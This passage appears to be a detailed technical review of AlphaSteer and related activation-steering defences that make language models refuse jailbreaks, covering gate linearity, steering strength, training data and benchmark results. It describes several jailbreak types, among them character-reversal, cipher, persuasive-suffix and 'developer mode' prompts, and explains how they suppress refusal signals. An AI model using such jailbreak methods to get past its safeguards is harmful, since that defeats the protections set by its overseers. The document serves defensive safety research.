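In the original results, vectors from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, below the mean difference and far below LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, which scored 0.615. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later came close to the LoRA score in *Steering LLMs?* by using a supervised procedure to select and label the autoencoder features. Since the choice of method can change a vector's score that much, the low score for probe weights may also depend partly on how Wu and colleagues trained the probe. A stronger penalty or fewer training steps would have moved the weights towards the mean difference, which scored higher.

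In experiments on images, too, the best methods for detecting a feature were not the best for steering. *SwordBench* (2026) tested vectors for features such as watermarks and blur in the activations of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Logistic regression and support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, were best at detection but fell short of perfect steering, as did methods based on simple statistics of the groups. Principal-component methods steered best, although they finished behind the mean difference in both *AxBench* and the multiple-choice tests.

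## What the method assumes about linearity

AlphaSteer's gated formula, h′ = h + λ(w·h)r, works only if the model is close to linear in several ways. The weighted sum w·h, which has no constant term, has to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. Adding more of r has to produce more refusal, and the same r has to work for every kind of request. The weights are fitted to activations at the last token of unsteered prompts, so they also have to work at other tokens and in layers that receive steered activations.

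### One weighted sum separates harmful from benign prompts

The regression is meant to produce a gate of 1 on every harmful prompt, while the projection is meant to keep it at 0 on every benign one. Sheng and colleagues plotted the lengths of the steering vectors and found that they were much shorter for benign prompts. The two distributions separated more clearly in deeper layers and when P kept more directions. Since a vector's length is proportional to the size of the gate, the plots support the linearity assumption for the layers the team chose.

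The main objection is that AlphaSteer reads activations at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that they cluster by whether the model refuses. Activations cluster by whether the prompt is harmful at an earlier position, the last token of the user's instruction. At the position AlphaSteer reads, a successful jailbreak therefore lies near harmless prompts that the model answers. In their conference slides, the team also reports that deleting the template marker after the instruction can stop a model from refusing the same prompt, which suggests that part of the decision forms in the template tokens.

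A linear gate can still detect a jailbreak whose activation lies near the harmless cluster. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures refusal and the second measures harmfulness. A refused harmful prompt is at (10, 1), an answered harmless prompt at (0, 0) and a jailbreak at (1, 1). The jailbreak is 9 units from the refused prompt and only 1.4 from the harmless one, so it clusters with the harmless one. But a gate with weights (0, 1) outputs 1 for both harmful prompts and 0 for the harmless one.

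The regression favours weights of this kind. Because r is the average activation on refused prompts minus the average on answered ones,

w·r = (average gate on refused prompts) − (average gate on answered prompts)

Least squares pushes the gate towards the same value for harmful prompts the model already refuses and those it doesn't, because both groups were used in the fit with a target of 1. A gate that relied on the refusal signal would be larger for the prompts the model already refuses, and the fit penalises that difference.

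The gate depends on the activation still containing information about harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppress the refusal signal, but some leave the harmfulness signal strong. They built a detector that uses the harmfulness signal in the model's own activations. On Qwen2, it caught 75 per cent of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Fitting AlphaSteer's gate at the last instruction token would use the position where this signal is clearest.

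Some jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal too. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks can suppress either signal before the model starts its reply, and proposes fine-tuning the model to couple the two directions. Without such training, no choice of weights can recover information missing from the activation. Requests written in cipher may be an example. On Llama, AlphaSteer refused 63 per cent of them but at least 92 per cent of every other kind of jailbreak in the main test. The model may not have decoded enough of the request by the last prompt token, although a gap in the training data could also explain the lower rate.

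### The gate needs no constant term

A linear function without a constant is zero at the zero vector, so using one as a gate treats that vector as the point where no steering is needed. Marshall and colleagues argue that the zero vector has no such meaning. Typical activations lie far from it, and the usual level of a behaviour in a network is rarely "none". They measure refusal from a reference point h₀ instead:

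a(h) = r·(h − h₀)/‖r‖²

This is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. With h₀ as the average activation on prompts that don't show the behaviour, a(h) averages 0 on those prompts and 1 on the group that does. To induce refusal, they replace h with

h′ = h + (1 − a(h))r

which moves every activation to the second group's average level along r, however much refusal it showed before. On Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts then had similar refusal rates. The match was nearly perfect with a target level of 1.5 instead of 1, whereas adding a fixed multiple of r left the rates more dependent on the prompt. The team tested ten models. On one of them, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, an edit that treated zero as neutral produced nonsense, and the affine version gave coherent text.

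Making every prompt refuse is useless as a defence, but the same issue arises for a gate. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested models that accept images, using the formula

h′ = h + λ(d·h)d

where d is a refusal vector computed from text and rescaled to length one. This is AlphaSteer's formula with d as both the gate vector and the steering vector, and without the projection. At one layer of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse to caption 96.4 per cent of safe images.

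The cause was a component along d that safe and unsafe images shared. If safe images sit at 6 along d and unsafe ones at 8, a gate proportional to position gives the safe images three quarters as much steering as the unsafe ones. Subtracting 6 first puts them at 0 and 2, so the safe images get no steering. D'Incà and colleagues used the average activation on randomly coloured images to estimate how much to subtract. After subtraction, unsafe images moved towards the refused text prompts and safe ones towards the accepted text prompts, and the separation improved across layers in all three models.

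AlphaSteer's projection does something similar. Let h̄ be the average benign activation. If P deletes h̄ completely, then w·h̄ = 0 and

w·h = w·(h − h̄)

so a gate without a constant already measures from the benign average. P deletes most of h̄ because it comes from the uncentred covariance. What remains is small whenever the projection works on individual prompts, because the squared length of Ph̄ can't exceed the average squared length of Ph over the benign sample.

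The projection discards more information than a constant term would, because it deletes whole directions where a constant would only shift the zero point. As a result, AlphaSteer can't detect a harmful request that differs from benign ones only by having more of something they all have. Suppose benign activations are (3, 0) and (5, 0), and harmful ones are (10, 0) and (12, 0). The projection P deletes the first coordinate, so every gate is zero. An affine gate of (x − 4)/7, where x is the first coordinate, gives the benign prompts −0.14 and 0.14 and the harmful ones 0.86 and 1.14.

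The neutral point can also move. The image experiments show that an average taken from text is a poor neutral point for images. A long system prompt or an unfamiliar chat template might cause a smaller shift of the same kind. A shift along directions that P keeps changes every prompt's gate by the same amount.

AlphaSteer's regression cannot use an intercept because all its targets are identical, but an intercept becomes useful when the fit also includes benign prompts with a different target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this with a logistic regression and uses the intercept to set a threshold along the weight vector. The method leaves activations on the wanted side unchanged, and in one version its correction to the others grows with their distance from the threshold.

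### More of the refusal vector produces more refusal

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive how λ should affect a reply in a simplified model. Each context has its own activation, and the score of each possible next token is a linear function of it. If p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, steering with a mean difference changes it to

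p′(z) ∝ p(z) exp(λM(z))

where M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts that show the target behaviour, minus its average after contexts that don't.

Suppose a reply can begin in three ways. "Sure" has a probability of 90 per cent and M = 0, "I" has 9 per cent and M = 2, and "Sorry" has 1 per cent and M = 3. Both "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals.

| λ | "Sure" | "I" | "Sorry" | Refusal in total |
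|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% | 99.95% |

The total follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of "I" rises and then falls, because steering raises a token's probability only while its M exceeds the current average, which keeps rising. Eventually the token with the largest M has all the probability, so the process that makes refusal certain also makes the text repetitive. In a real transformer, activations are normalised before the output, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when λ is large enough, the next-token probabilities depend only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt.

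They tested these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts, such as joy and sycophancy. The share of replies showing the concept mostly followed an S-curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely token. Refusal was not one of the concepts, but AlphaSteer's results on Llama have a similar shape. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks refused. AdvPrompter writes persuasive suffixes in ordinary language, and FlipAttack disguises requests by reversing characters or words.

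| λ | AdvPrompter | FlipAttack (FMM) | FlipAttack (FCS) | FlipAttack (FCW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 88 | 49 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 84 |

Refusal never falls as λ rises, so the premise holds over this range, but the increase is far from proportional. For the FlipAttack variants, steering has almost no effect up to 0.3, and the default setting of 0.5 lies just above the steep part of the curve. Lowering it by a tenth would cut refusals of the last variant from 84 to 18 per cent.

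Beyond some strength, more steering can make the model less safe. D'Incà and colleagues tested λ up to 3 on Gemma 3 4B, and safety was already deteriorating at 2. Text can also quickly become incoherent as strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used mean-difference vectors for a different behaviour at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. All 313 replies were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5.

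A refusal rate can hide a collapse into nonsense. Sheng and colleagues had GPT-4o label each reply to a jailbreak as either "reject" or "jailbreak", with no option for nonsense. In one published example, Llama answered an encoded request with a garbled string both before and after they added the fixed vector r. The reported refusal rate with r was 100 per cent on that type of jailbreak, so the judge probably counted the garbled reply as a refusal.

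The gate reduces the damage steering does on benign prompts. In the simplified model, the increase in prediction loss is proportional to λ² for small λ. The gate multiplies λ, so a benign prompt with a gate of 0.1 has about a hundredth of the increase it would have with a gate of 1. To choose λ, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

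### One refusal vector is enough

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control keeps improving as they add up to t directions and hardly improves after that. They used clustering, singular value decomposition and principal component analysis to extract one, two, three or five directions from the activation differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in 200 pairs. Clustering with a single cluster gives the mean difference.

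To test whether these directions induce refusal, the team steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 50 harmless queries and counted coherent refusals. Steering with one direction worked almost as well as steering with several. The methods also produced distinct directions that worked about equally well, with all three succeeding on Qwen and two on Llama.

A second kind of refusal, general refusal, was more complex, and even five directions failed to control it. The team studied it by contrasting a model's instructed refusals of harmless queries with its ordinary answers to the same queries. Control meant being able to both induce and remove refusal. On Llama, the directions failed at removal, and control largely stopped improving after three directions. Failing to remove refusal is less damaging for a defence against jailbreaks, which needs to induce it. The result also comes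 from only two models, neither larger than 8 billion parameters.

A direction that is sufficient to cause refusal need not be the only one. Suppose later layers produce a refusal when b·h exceeds a threshold τ. Adding a vector v reaches the threshold at a strength of

λ = (τ − b·h)/(b·v)

so every v with b·v > 0 is sufficient, which is half of all possible directions. They differ in how far they must move the activation. A vector of length one whose cosine similarity to b is 0.1 needs a step ten times as long as one along b, and a longer step is more likely to disrupt the text.

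This explains how very different vectors can have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, yet steering along either makes the model refuse. Joad and colleagues likewise compare steering to a single control knob, because all eleven of their directions raised refusals in the same way. These findings are evidence against treating a successful r as the place where the model stores refusal, but they don't count against AlphaSteer, which needs only an r sufficient to cause refusal.

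The number of directions may also depend on how developers trained the model. Labunets (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* and linked the concentration of refusal in few dimensions to training examples whose refusals repeatedly begin the same way. A single vector might therefore work less well on a model trained on refusals with more varied wording.

The evidence above concerns r, the vector that AlphaSteer adds. The gate also uses a single direction, w, to detect every kind of harmful request. This is less restrictive than it seems, because if the average projected activations of k harmful categories are linearly independent, some w gives a gate of exactly 1 on all k averages. For example, w = (1, 1) works for averages of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Problems arise when categories point in nearly opposite directions. Averages of (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.1) require w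 = (1, 19), and the ridge penalty would shrink the large second coefficient, leaving the second category with too little steering.

### Weights fitted at the last prompt token hold elsewhere

Sheng and colleagues' steering formula is indexed by layer but not by token, so it defines a gate for any position.

Steering vectors are often applied at token positions where they weren't measured. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates its directions at the final prompt position and adds them at every position during generation, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes refusal vectors from the template tokens and adds them to each generated token. This mismatch can only make r less suitable if the vector is fixed, but with a gate it also changes how much of r is added. P removes the directions in which benign activations vary at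 the last prompt token, but activations in the middle of a word or sentence may vary in other directions. If they do, what remains after projection would be large on ordinary text.

The toxicity experiments in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* suggest that token position matters, since AlphaSteer did better in them when fitted to averages over all tokens. The competing method, which gates each token separately, still outperformed it on all three models, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering every token can also raise perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a language model to predict. In experiments on behaviours other than refusal, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) found that perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.0 without steering to 48.6 with every token steered, but only to 27.2 when a gate selected a fifth of the tokens to steer.

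One reply is that refusal depends mostly on how the answer begins. Arditi and colleagues estimate whether a model will refuse using only the probabilities for the first token of its response, because refusals in each model family tend to start with the same few tokens. D'Incà and colleagues steer only the prompt and the first generated token. On this view, the regression weights need to be accurate only at the position that supplied the training data.

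A model that starts with a refusal can still comply later in the same response. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a jailbreak told Qwen to answer twice, once normally and once in "developer mode". Under conditional steering, Qwen began the normal answer with an apology, then complied in the second. With AlphaSteer, it gave a single refusal.

Steering at several layers raises a similar problem, since each fit uses activations from an unsteered model while later layers receive steered ones. As shown earlier, steering at one layer changes the next layer's gate by λ(w·h) times the dot product of the next layer's w and the earlier layer's r. Within one layer, w·r equals the gap between the average gates of refused and answered prompts, which the regression pushes towards zero. If neighbouring layers have similar refusal vectors, the change in the next gate should also be small. However,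 this calculation covers only the part of the steering that passes through unchanged. Attention and the feed-forward network also respond to the steered activation, and the fit does not limit what they add.

Sheng and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions as λ rose from 0 to 0.4. Benign activations stayed almost still, and harmful ones moved towards a single direction, as the formula predicts for one layer. This suggests that steering several layers doesn't scatter the activations, although a two-dimensional plot can miss movement in the other 4,094 dimensions. Fitting the layers in order, using activations recorded while the earlier layers are being steered, would avoid the mismatch between the activations used for fitting and those that occur during steering. It would require an extra pass over the harmful prompts for every layer.

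### Replacing the linear map with a two-layer network

Sheng and colleagues tested the linear map on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing it with a two-layer neural network. The defence success rate is an average over seven types of jailbreak, and the utility score is the average of the four rows below it.

| Measure (%) | Unsteered | Linear map | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success rate | 48.0 | 91.9 | 93.4 |
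| Utility score | 67.1 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Harmless-sounding requests answered (XSTest) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 63.6 |
| Win rate on general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 50.0 | 48.1 | 41.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 45.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 |

The network's lead in defence is negligible. The linear map's published results for the seven jailbreak types average 92.7 per cent, not 91.9, which halves the gap. The network refused 70 per cent of ciphered requests against the linear map's 63, but 95 per cent against 100 on ReNeLLM, which hides requests inside tasks such as editing a table. The network's loss of utility is much larger than its lead in defence, and comes mostly from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous and from lower scores in competition mathematics. Its small lead on school mathematics means little because the two mathematics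 tests have only 100 questions each.

The paper attributes the loss to possible overfitting, since the network may have too many parameters for the amount of data. This is plausible, but an overfitted network usually fits its training prompts much better than new ones, and the paper doesn't report training errors. The network also defended well against jailbreak types absent from its training data. If anything failed to generalise, it was the network's ability to leave benign prompts unsteered.

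Another possible explanation is that every harmful prompt has the same target, r. If the network has constant terms, it can fit all of these prompts perfectly by always outputting r, as a linear regression with an intercept would. Projecting the input doesn't prevent this, because the network could output r even when its input is zero. Training may have partly reached this solution, so that the network steers every prompt to some degree. In the same tests, the fixed vector r had a utility score of 29.1 and the network scored 56.1, which puts the network between fixed steering and the linear gate. Adding benign training prompts with a target of zero would correct such a fault, but adding more harmful prompts would not.

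The comparison therefore supports the linear map as the safer choice under AlphaSteer's objective, but it doesn't show that harmful and benign activations are linearly separable. A network can use differences that a linear gate can't, such as the size of a coordinate regardless of its sign. Testing whether real activations contain such differences would require including benign prompts in both maps' training data and choosing the strength λ so that their defence rates are equal. Too large a λ would also produce the network's slightly higher refusal and much lower utility, and the paper reports the network at only one operating point.

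## Which prompts the fit must have seen

AlphaSteer computes r from harmful prompts that the model refused or answered, P from benign prompts, and w from a larger set of harmful prompts. If the prompts used for r are too few or too alike, steering adds the wrong vector, and no gate can correct it. A benign prompt unlike those used for P may get a large gate, which makes the model refuse it. If a harmful prompt is unlike those used for w, its gate may be too small to stop the model from answering.

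### Prompts for the refusal vector

The choice of dataset can change r a great deal even when the number of prompts stays the same. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors from seven safety datasets. From each dataset, they used 128 requests paired with refusals and 128 paired with compliant answers. They scored each vector by the share of responses it could switch at some strength, averaged over inducing and removing refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores ranged from 0.667 with Do-Not-Answer to 0.960 with WildGuardMix.

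Bodin and colleagues recommend taking the examples from the model's own fine-tuning data. Three of the seven datasets are in the fine-tuning data for Tülu-3-8B, another model built on Llama 3.1. On Tülu, vectors built from these three datasets averaged 0.957, compared with 0.891 for the other four. Most of the gap comes from Do-Not-Answer; without it, the other three average 0.945. The datasets in Tülu's fine-tuning data also did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't known to have trained on them, so their advantage may come from the prompts themselves and not from the model having seen them.

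Data for AlphaSteer's contrast is harder to find, because it needs harmful prompts that the model answers. *PatchBench* ran eight open models on 15,314 prompts from jailbreak benchmarks, and a safety classifier found unsafe answers in 6,380 of the 122,512 cases, or 5.2 per cent. *PatchBench* used 300 answered prompts for r, and finding that many at this rate takes about 5,800 attempts. It would take 300,000 attempts with a model that answers one such prompt in a thousand.

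With few answered prompts, r is noisy. If V is the total variance of the activations within each group, the expected squared error of r is

V(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Suppose a model answers 36 of 720 harmful prompts. AlphaSteer's procedure discards refused prompts at random until 36 remain, which gives an error of 0.056V, about twice the 0.029V from keeping all 684. A difference of means doesn't require groups of equal size, so random discarding only adds noise. *PatchBench* kept 1,200 refused prompts alongside its 300 answered ones, which gives the same precision as 480 prompts in each group.

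Researchers can also use jailbreaks to get more answered prompts, but this introduces a bias that more data won't remove. If a share q of a group comes from a source whose average activation differs by μ, the group's average moves by qμ, however many prompts it contains. Bodin and colleagues derive this formula for examples from outside a model's training data. Since r subtracts the average of the answered group, filling half of that group with role-play jailbreaks would add −μ/2 to r. Steering would then push activations away from role-play as well as towards refusal. Including the same proportion of role-play prompts in the refused group would cancel the difference. If the model answers no harmful prompts, r must come from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, with the drawbacks described earlier.

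A shortage of refusals causes a similar problem. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared refusal directions extracted in four languages. The model had little safety alignment in Bashkir and Tajik, and the directions from those languages were too weak or noisy to affect refusal in any of the four. The English direction worked in all of them. The tests removed refusal, so they only suggest that an English r would also induce it in other languages.

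### Benign prompts and coverage

To measure how well the benign sample represents a new benign prompt, Sheng and colleagues use projection-energy coverage:

coverage(h) = ‖Pₖh‖² / ‖h‖²

Here Pₖ is the projection onto the top k principal components of the benign training activations. Coverage is 1 when the new activation lies entirely within those directions and 0 when it lies entirely outside them. For Llama, k is 1,638, the same as the number of directions P removes. If Pₖ and P use the same eigenvectors, 1 − coverage is the share of the activation's squared length that remains after P is applied and reaches the gate.

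Coverage of benign test prompts was between 0.959 and 0.993 across Llama's layers. Between 0.7 and 4.1 per cent of the squared length therefore remains, or 8 to 20 per cent of the length.

High coverage can be misleading when all activations share a large average. Suppose the benign activations lie close to (10, 0, 0), so that Pₖ keeps only the first coordinate. A new prompt at (10, 0, 2) has a coverage of 100/104 = 0.96, even though the sample lacks the only feature that distinguishes this prompt from the average. Harmful prompts could score just as high. It would be more informative to compare their coverage with that of benign prompts, or to subtract the average before measuring coverage.

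Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by computing P from fewer benign prompts. The table gives percentages for Llama.

| Benign prompts | Harmless-sounding requests answered (XSTest) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 91.2 | 46 | 84 | 92.7 |
| 3,000 | 58 | 37 | 78 | 92.1 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 31 | 46 | 99.7 |

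The overall utility score, which also includes the win rate on general instructions, fell from 67.3 with 14,000 prompts to 52.9 with 3,000. All three benign scores in the table were even lower with 1,000. Coverage, which Sheng and colleagues plotted at each sample size, fell along with utility.

The last column averages the published results for the seven types of jailbreak. These averages don't always match the ones printed in the paper. The mismatch noted earlier for 14,000 prompts is small, but the one for 3,000 is larger, as the paper prints 98.7. Six of the seven results for 3,000 prompts are identical to those for 14,000, so the row may contain a copying error, in which case 98.7 could be the correct figure. The unsteered model's results average 49.4, which matches some of the paper's tables, but the main table has 48.0. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that refusal of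 jailbreaks stayed high.

With a benign sample of 1,000 prompts, the model refused every ciphered request, up from 63 per cent, but it also failed to answer about half of the harmless-sounding ones. The smaller sample let more steering through for harmful and harmless prompts alike, so the rise to 99.7 per cent doesn't mean that the gate became better at detecting harm.

The proof that benign prompts receive no steering holds exactly in the worst of these three cases, where the 1,000 training prompts are fewer than the dimensions and P deletes all their activations. But, as with the 32-sentence samples described earlier, the data give no basis for choosing among the directions with eigenvalues of zero. If part of a new activation lies outside the sample's span, P keeps on average 79 per cent of that part's squared length. With 14,000 prompts, P deletes the training activations only approximately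 but removes much more of new ones.

### Leaving out a subject

Besides Alpaca and CoCoNot, the benign data included 900 training problems from MATH, which brings the total to 14,900, not the stated 14,000. Sheng and colleagues removed the mathematics prompts to test whether the projection would still protect performance on mathematics. Average coverage of mathematics prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.92, but accuracy hardly changed.

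| Model | MATH, with / without mathematics data | GSM8K, with / without mathematics data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46 / 48 | 84 / 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65 / 64 | 95 / 91 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 43 / 43 | 79 / 78 |

The largest loss is four questions out of 100.

The share of squared length outside the covered directions more than doubled, from 3 to 8 per cent, without a matching loss of accuracy. The gate's formula allows this, because

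|w·h| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × √(1 − coverage)

Lower coverage raises the limit on the gate, here by a factor of about 1.6, but the gate itself grows only if the uncovered part of the activation points along w. Coverage is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't predict how much steering a prompt will receive. The experiment is a mild test of an unseen subject, since Alpaca's general instructions probably include some arithmetic.

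*PatchBench* reports a less favourable independent result. Its refit of AlphaSteer also took benign prompts from Alpaca and CoCoNot, without MATH. Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by 2.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 4.9 on Qwen 2.5 3B, 10.2 on Gemma 3 4B and 10.3 on Mistral 7B. Poor coverage of the prompt format could explain part of the loss, because each MMLU prompt placed five solved questions before the one to answer, while Alpaca's prompts are single instructions. Two other choices could also have contributed. The team recorded the training activations without the template tokens that open the model's reply, so even a familiar request ended on a different token when the model was in use. They also chose the steering strength by refusal and acceptance rates, which wouldn't reveal a loss of knowledge.

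### How many directions to keep

Coverage depends on how many directions P deletes as well as on the benign sample. Sheng and colleagues varied the share that P keeps on Llama, with these results:

| Share kept | Directions deleted | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Utility score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,686 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| 0.3 | 2,867 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 0.6 | 1,638 | 92.7 | 67.3 |
| 0.9 | 410 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
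| 0.99 | 41 | 98.9 | 42.1 |

The refusal rates again come from the individual results and differ from the paper's printed averages by at most 0.1 points, except at 0.6. The printed average for the highest setting is 98.8.

Lowering the value from its default of 0.6 to 0.3 leaves the refusal rate and utility almost unchanged. Even the 410 directions that benign prompts use least are enough to make the model refuse 82 per cent of jailbreaks, with no measurable loss of utility. Raising the value from 0.6 to 0.99 increases refusal by six points but reduces utility by 25.

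The loss at 0.99 also falls on different prompts from the loss with 3,000 benign prompts, so a single utility score can hide which prompts have lost their protection. Keeping 99 per cent of directions cut the school mathematics score to 33 per cent, while the model still answered 78 per cent of harmless-sounding requests. With the smaller sample, the school mathematics score held at 78 per cent, and the largest loss was on harmless-sounding requests.

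Sheng and colleagues choose the share by how clearly benign and harmful steering vectors separate in length. These results also count against that method, because the separation improves as P keeps more directions, so relying on it alone would favour settings at which utility collapses.

### Harmful prompts in unfamiliar formats

If the harmful training prompts have poor coverage, steering is usually too weak. The gate vector w is a weighted sum of the projected harmful training activations, so any part of a new activation perpendicular to all of them adds nothing to the gate. On Llama, this is true of at least 458 of the directions that P keeps. A new prompt may also only weakly share the features that w relies on, like the unseen harmful prompt with a gate of 0.2 in the three-coordinate example.

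The harmful set must also match the benign set in format. Half of AlphaSteer's harmful prompts are jailbreaks, many of which wrap a request in a story or a long set of instructions. If few benign prompts have such wrapping, P doesn't delete the features that encode it, and the regression can use them as signs of harm. The steering would then also affect harmless stories and role-play. Such a mismatch may be why AlphaSteer on Llama mostly over-refused harmless requests built like harmful ones in *PatchBench*. Adding harmless prompts in the same formats to the benign set would remove the cue.

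To test whether the gate transfers to new jailbreaks, Sheng and colleagues excluded all seven test families from the training data, along with the 100 harmful questions that the test jailbreaks disguise. They then measured word overlap between training and test prompts with BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.050, and 98 per cent of test prompts scored below 0.3.

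This rules out copied text but not similar content. The 100 test questions and 420 of the training prompts come from AdvBench, so the test mainly covers new ways of disguising familiar kinds of request. BLEU is also a poor measure of similarity for encoded prompts, which share almost no word sequences with ordinary text even when the underlying request is the same.

A further test used 329 harmful requests from WildGuard's test set. Llama refused 70.5 per cent of them without steering and all of them at λ = 0.5. The regression's training prompts include 280 from WildGuardMix, the same project's dataset. The test therefore shows transfer to new requests from a partly familiar source, although Sheng and colleagues call the set out-of-distribution.

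Formats that scramble a request's letters or words needed stronger steering, and Llama refused most of them reliably only near the default strength of 0.5. The activations of such prompts may lie outside the harmful training data, which would make their gates small. A prompt with a gate of 0.2 receives only 0.1r at λ = 0.5. Alternatively, the gate may be normal, but the model doesn't detect that the request is harmful and so needs more of r than usual before it refuses. Training on scrambled examples could correct a small gate, whereas the second problem calls for a larger λ or a different r. Recording w·h for each prompt would distinguish the two explanations, which refusal rates can't do.

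### Other languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested refusal in 23 languages on the three models that Sheng and colleagues used. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, and 43.9 per cent in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Khmer.

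A mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless prompts, computed from the high-resource languages, still separated the two groups in most other languages, so the models had kept the information about harm. But low-resource harmful prompts lay lower along this direction, and the models needed more of it added before they refused them. If AlphaSteer's gate shifts in the same way, it would add less of r to low-resource harmful prompts, even though refusing them takes a larger addition.

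Aziz and colleagues compared other gates on the six low-resource languages, but didn't test AlphaSteer. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Every method had training data from the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language.

| Method | Average selectivity (points) |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.0 |
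| CAST | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 6.8 |
| Logistic gate by Aziz and colleagues | 54.5 |

CAST was no more selective than leaving the models unsteered, and models steered with AdaSteer refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The logistic gate also weakens refusal on prompts it classifies as harmless, so its gain doesn't come only from inducing refusal.

The few target-language examples mattered most on Llama. A gate fitted only to the high-resource languages lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0, and adding the 64 examples raised it to 41.5. One or two examples of each class were often enough to improve the classification threshold, but using so few to compute a new direction usually worked less well. AlphaSteer's gate has no threshold to recalibrate, but adapting it to a new language might similarly take only a small sample to adjust the steering strength.

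Aziz and colleagues also checked whether failures came from the gate missing a harmful prompt or from the added direction not producing a refusal, a question that remains open for scrambled prompts. The gate had missed 94 per cent of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered after steering. On Qwen, the gate had flagged 68 per cent of such prompts, but adding the direction didn't produce a refusal. More varied training data for the gate would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

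*PatchBench* includes French and Spanish translations among its harmful test prompts but combines them with paraphrases and misspellings in one score. French and Spanish are both high-resource languages, so even separate scores wouldn't cover the hardest cases, which are low-resource languages.

### Long conversations and reasoning models

AlphaSteer's training and test sets consist of single requests. Late in a conversation, the activation at the last prompt token also reflects earlier turns. If this moves benign activations along directions that P keeps, the method could steer harmless follow-up questions. A harmful request spread over several turns may not resemble the training prompts at any token. Both the benign and the harmful training sets would need conversations of varied length, because adding them only to the harmful set could lead the regression to associate length with harm.

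Sheng and colleagues list large reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, as untested. In experiments on removing refusal from a DeepSeek reasoning model, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the chain of thought partly rebuilt refusal signals after a change at the template tokens. Reasoning might likewise undo a refusal that steering induces. If so, the fit would need activations recorded during the reasoning as well as those from the last prompt token.

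*Chain of Risk* (2026) applied another adaptive steering method to three reasoning models and lowered the rate of unsafe content in all of them, both on held-out prompts and on prompts from unfamiliar sources. The rate fell in the reasoning as well as the final answers, although some of the unfamiliar sources remained difficult.

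## Results of the fitted gate against fixed mean-difference steering

To isolate the effect of the gate, Sheng and colleagues steered each of three models twice with the same r, adding λr to every prompt in one run and λ(w·h)r in the other. They disguised each of 100 harmful questions from AdvBench with seven types of jailbreak. To measure utility, they used 250 harmless questions that sound harmful (XSTest), general instructions (AlpacaEval), and 100 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

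### The same vector with and without the gate

The table gives the average percentage of jailbreaks refused and the average score on the four utility benchmarks. CAST, the threshold method, uses its own refusal vector.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Fixed r | AlphaSteer | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Jailbreaks refused | 48.0 | 100 | 91.9 | 80.6 |
| | Utility | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 | 30.2 |
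| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Jailbreaks refused | 20.6 | 100 | 97.3 | 67.3 |
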